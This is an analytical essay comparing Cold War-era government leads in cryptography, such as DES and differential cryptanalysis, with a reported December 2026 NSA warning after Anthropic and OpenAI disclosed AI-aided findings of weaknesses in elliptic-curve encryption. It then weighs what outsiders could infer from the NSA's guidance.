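| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

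Williamson's lead is the least clear. In August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper came out, he wrote up the simpler version that they published.

### Could language models have stayed secret?

These leads depended largely on who employed the experts. Around 1970, few universities did any research on ciphers, while GCHQ and the NSA recruited mathematicians mainly for that work. IBM was the main other employer of cipher researchers, and the NSA persuaded it to keep its findings secret. Between 2020 and 2022, by contrast, the leading language model researchers worked at companies and universities, and most of them published. An agency trying to suppress their findings would have needed the cooperation of several competing companies and of researchers in other countries.

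The research was also cheap. Cocks needed only an evening and no equipment, and a colleague could check his answer by reading it. Language models partly meet this condition, since an agency could have afforded to train a secret copy of GPT-3. But nobody could have discovered the scaling laws in an evening, and researchers could learn what a bigger model could do only by building it.

GCHQ's discovery was also easier to keep secret because the agency sold no product from which an outsider could work it out. A secret can survive even in a public product if the clue is hard enough to interpret, as it was with DES. An agency could have used a language model internally without revealing it. But OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in 2020, and customers could see what it did by typing a prompt. A secret government model would have had to stay ahead of a public product that kept improving.

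Codebreakers also have an unusually strong reason to keep quiet, because an opponent who learns of an attack can switch to another cipher. In an internal history written in 1987, Ellis observed that scientists usually gain by publishing, whereas cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it. A language model keeps working however many people know about it. An agency might still have hidden one to keep rivals from copying it, but companies needed customers, investors and recruits, so they had good reason to announce what they had built.

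The shortage of experts in government matters most here. Low research costs can make up for it only if a few people can do the work, and the other two conditions just help an agency keep a discovery it has already made.

The comparison also fails because a mathematical method does not go out of date. Cocks's result was as good in 1977 as in 1973, while a language model that was exceptional in 2020 was ordinary by 2022. An agency could have kept a lead in language models only by making new discoveries every year. Even a lasting lead would not have been a forecast. GCHQ knew a fact that others did not, but it could not tell from that fact how quickly cryptography would advance next.

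We also cannot estimate from the table how often governments lead, because it includes only discoveries that somebody eventually disclosed. Agencies may have kept others secret for longer, and they may have missed many that academics made first.

### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the encryption in use today (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the affected systems.

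Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies have not explained how much of the work the models did on their own. Both said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the companies knew before officials did.

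VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. If the timing is right, some officials knew about two to six months before the public warning.

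The information then spread to a few more people. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, also said his company had received a briefing. The companies' private knowledge had become classified, and officials knew before informed outsiders because the companies had told them.

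Lattice problems underlie the main post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace the cryptographic methods people use now. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of these problems that would require a quantum computer. Outside cryptographers who reviewed it called the scale of the computation "galactic", according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). The secret discovery concerns weaknesses in the current methods. The two companies confirmed that it was unrelated to the lattice work, and Whitehouse said it was "not in the same ballpark".

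### What outsiders could infer

Cryptographers began reading the NSA's guidance for clues within hours, as earlier cryptographers had studied the DES tables. The guidance told operators to look for several methods that the NSA had not approved, including "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521". Elliptic curve cryptography is a form of public-key encryption that relies on a different mathematical problem from RSA and uses much shorter keys. The number in a curve's name is its key size in bits, and many websites and messaging apps use 256-bit curves.

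The same day, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Most of the methods on the NSA's list use curves of about that size, and the list does not include RSA. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would not be a great threat without better quantum computers, and the NSA did not mention any.

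Simple arithmetic shows why a larger curve might survive. The best published attack on an n-bit curve takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Suppose that a new attack needed only 2^(n/3), a figure invented for illustration:

| Curve | Published attack | Invented attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2⁸⁵ steps |
| 384-bit | 2¹⁹² steps | 2¹²⁸ steps |

A very rich attacker might manage 2⁸⁵ steps, but 2¹²⁸ is far beyond any computer. The same discovery could therefore endanger the smaller curve and leave the larger one safe for now.

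Valsorda's reading is plausible, but the list alone doesn't establish it. The NSA had already dropped the common 256-bit curve P-256 from its approved methods in 2015, so a list of unapproved methods would have included it even if nobody had found anything new. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any of the methods as broken. Google's next step gives Valsorda's reading some independent support. Google had taken part in the private talks, and its Chrome browser is dropping certificates (the files that prove a website's identity) that use P-256 but not those that use RSA.

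People disagree about whether the discovery affects RSA. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), however, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who told people to assume that the problem covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Unlike the other commentators, he had received a briefing. But he was urging everyone to upgrade, and quantum computers threaten RSA anyway, so he may not have been describing the discovery itself.

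Outsiders can also watch what informed people do. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to upgrade their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Moving the date up is costly and suggests they take the weaknesses seriously. Britain's cyber agency, which also knows of the discovery, has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

### Had the NSA known since 2015?

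Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had long known how to attack 256-bit curves and warned the public only when AI was about to expose the method. If he is right, the agency was at least 11 years ahead, a lead comparable to the one on differential cryptanalysis.

Wang's evidence is the NSA's behaviour. In 2005 the agency urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it advised those who had not yet moved to save their money and wait for post-quantum methods. It also dropped P-256 while keeping P-384, and allowed RSA again. The NSA cited the threat from quantum computers. Wang objects that these would break RSA too, so they do not explain why the agency became stricter only about elliptic curves. He also asks how it could be so confident in 2026 that P-384 was still safe if it had only just learned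 of the attack.

There are less dramatic explanations. The NSA often demands a wide margin of safety, and it may have allowed RSA to avoid replacing old equipment twice. It also called P-384 only a temporary measure in 2026, which does not require much confidence. Whitehouse said the discovery was "new", although he might not know everything the NSA knows.

An unexplained choice by the NSA is not always evidence of secret knowledge. In the late 1990s, NSA engineers generated the starting numbers, or seeds, for several standard elliptic curves, and nobody could later remember how. Some people suspected that the seeds hid a weakness. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) recounts how researchers at Anthropic recovered the method in October 2026. The engineers had used an ordinary random number generator that took the time as its starting point, and the seeds concealed nothing of interest.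 Outsiders could not distinguish this case from DES, where the NSA's unexplained choice had concealed real knowledge, until they had done the mathematics themselves.

Wang's theory therefore remains a conjecture. Even if it is true, it concerns secret knowledge about elliptic curves and would not show that the NSA had foreseen what AI could do.

### A shorter secret than in 1974

The handling of the 2026 discoveries resembles that of DES. In both cases, companies found or shared a powerful technique and agreed with the NSA to say little about it. IBM's secret lasted 16 years because hardly anyone else was looking. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses separately within recent months, so other developers with similar models could probably find them too. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". The NSA had much less to gain from a long silence than in 1974,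 and a strong reason to get people to upgrade before someone else found the weaknesses.

There is little sign that officials anticipated the discoveries. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order giving agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. If officials had expected AI to find weaknesses in current encryption within months, they would have had good reason to set earlier dates. According to VandeHei, the companies' reports "spooked the NSA", which employs more codebreaking experts than any other American agency and had more reason than most to expect the discoveries.
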